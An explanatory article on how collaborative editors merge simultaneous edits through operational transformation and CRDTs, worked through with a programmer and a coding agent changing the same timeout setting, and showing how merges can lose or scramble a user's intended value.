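Shared document editors such as Google Docs combine changes continuously, so nobody has to merge separate copies at the end. The older method, operational transformation, dates from 1989. Each person's software sends small operations, such as "insert this text at position 0", and adjusts the operations it receives to allow for changes their sender had not yet seen.

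Suppose the file contains `timeout=30`. The programmer replaces the 3 with a 6. Counting from 0, the 3 is at position 8, so her operation is replace(8, "6"). At the same moment the agent renames the setting to `http_timeout` with insert(0, "http_"). If the agent's copy applied her operation unchanged after its own, position 8 would now be the "e" in "timeout", and the line would become `http_tim6out=30`. The software therefore moves her operation five places to the right:

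T(replace(8, "6"), insert(0, "http_")) = replace(13, "6")

Here T(a, b) is operation a, adjusted for the fact that b has already happened. The agent's copy now reads `http_timeout=60`. The programmer's copy applies the operations in the other order. Her replacement doesn't move any text, so the agent's insertion needs no adjustment, and she gets the same line. For any two simultaneous operations a and b on a document S, the adjustment has to satisfy

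apply(apply(S, a), T(b, a)) = apply(apply(S, b), T(a, b))

This ensures that the two copies agree, but both could contain the same nonsense. In 1998, Chengzheng Sun and colleagues added a second requirement, called intention preservation. They defined an operation's intention as its effect on the document as it stood when its author issued the operation. A system preserves intentions if every operation has that effect on every copy and doesn't change the effects of operations made independently of it. In the example, the programmer intends to turn the 3 into a 6, and the agent intends to put "http_" at the front. The line `http_timeout=60` preserves both intentions, but `http_tim6out=30` doesn't preserve the programmer's.

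Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) achieve the same goal differently. A typical CRDT for text gives every character a permanent identifier. The programmer's software sends "delete character 41 and insert a 6 after character 40", which means the same thing even if those characters have moved. Copies can receive simultaneous operations in any order and still end up identical, so CRDTs suit people who work offline and reconnect later.

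Both methods prevent lost updates among people who are typing. A coding agent usually outputs a passage or a whole file instead of keystrokes, so the harness has to work out the operations by comparing the agent's text with an earlier version. If the harness compares an outdated file with the current one, it will produce the operation "replace the 6 with a 3", and the system will preserve that operation.

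"Intention" here also means only the effect of an edit, which is much less than it means in ordinary speech. Even typing 600 by mistake has an intention in this sense, because it puts 600 in the document. If two people want different things, preserving the effect of each keystroke may satisfy neither of them.

Suppose the programmer changes the timeout from 30 to 60 by replacing the 3 with a 6, while the agent changes it from 30 to 45 by deleting both digits and typing new ones. The merged document loses the 3 and the 0, and keeps the 6 and the 45. The timeout is now 645 or 456 seconds, depending on how the system orders two insertions at the same place. Every copy agrees and contains all the text that was typed, but the timeout is neither the programmer's 60 seconds nor the agent's 45.

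Treating the number as a single value avoids this. The system can then keep only the latest write, which loses one person's choice, or keep both values and ask someone to pick. Only the second option protects the 60, because it leaves the decision to a person.

Sometimes the user's and the agent's changes don't visibly conflict. The programmer sets the timeout to 60 while the agent, in another file, adds a rule that cancels any export after 40 seconds. Both changes merge cleanly and the existing tests pass, but her 45-second reports still fail. A test that ran a large report would catch the problem. The agent might also have caught it if she had explained why she wanted 60 in a one-line comment beside the number.
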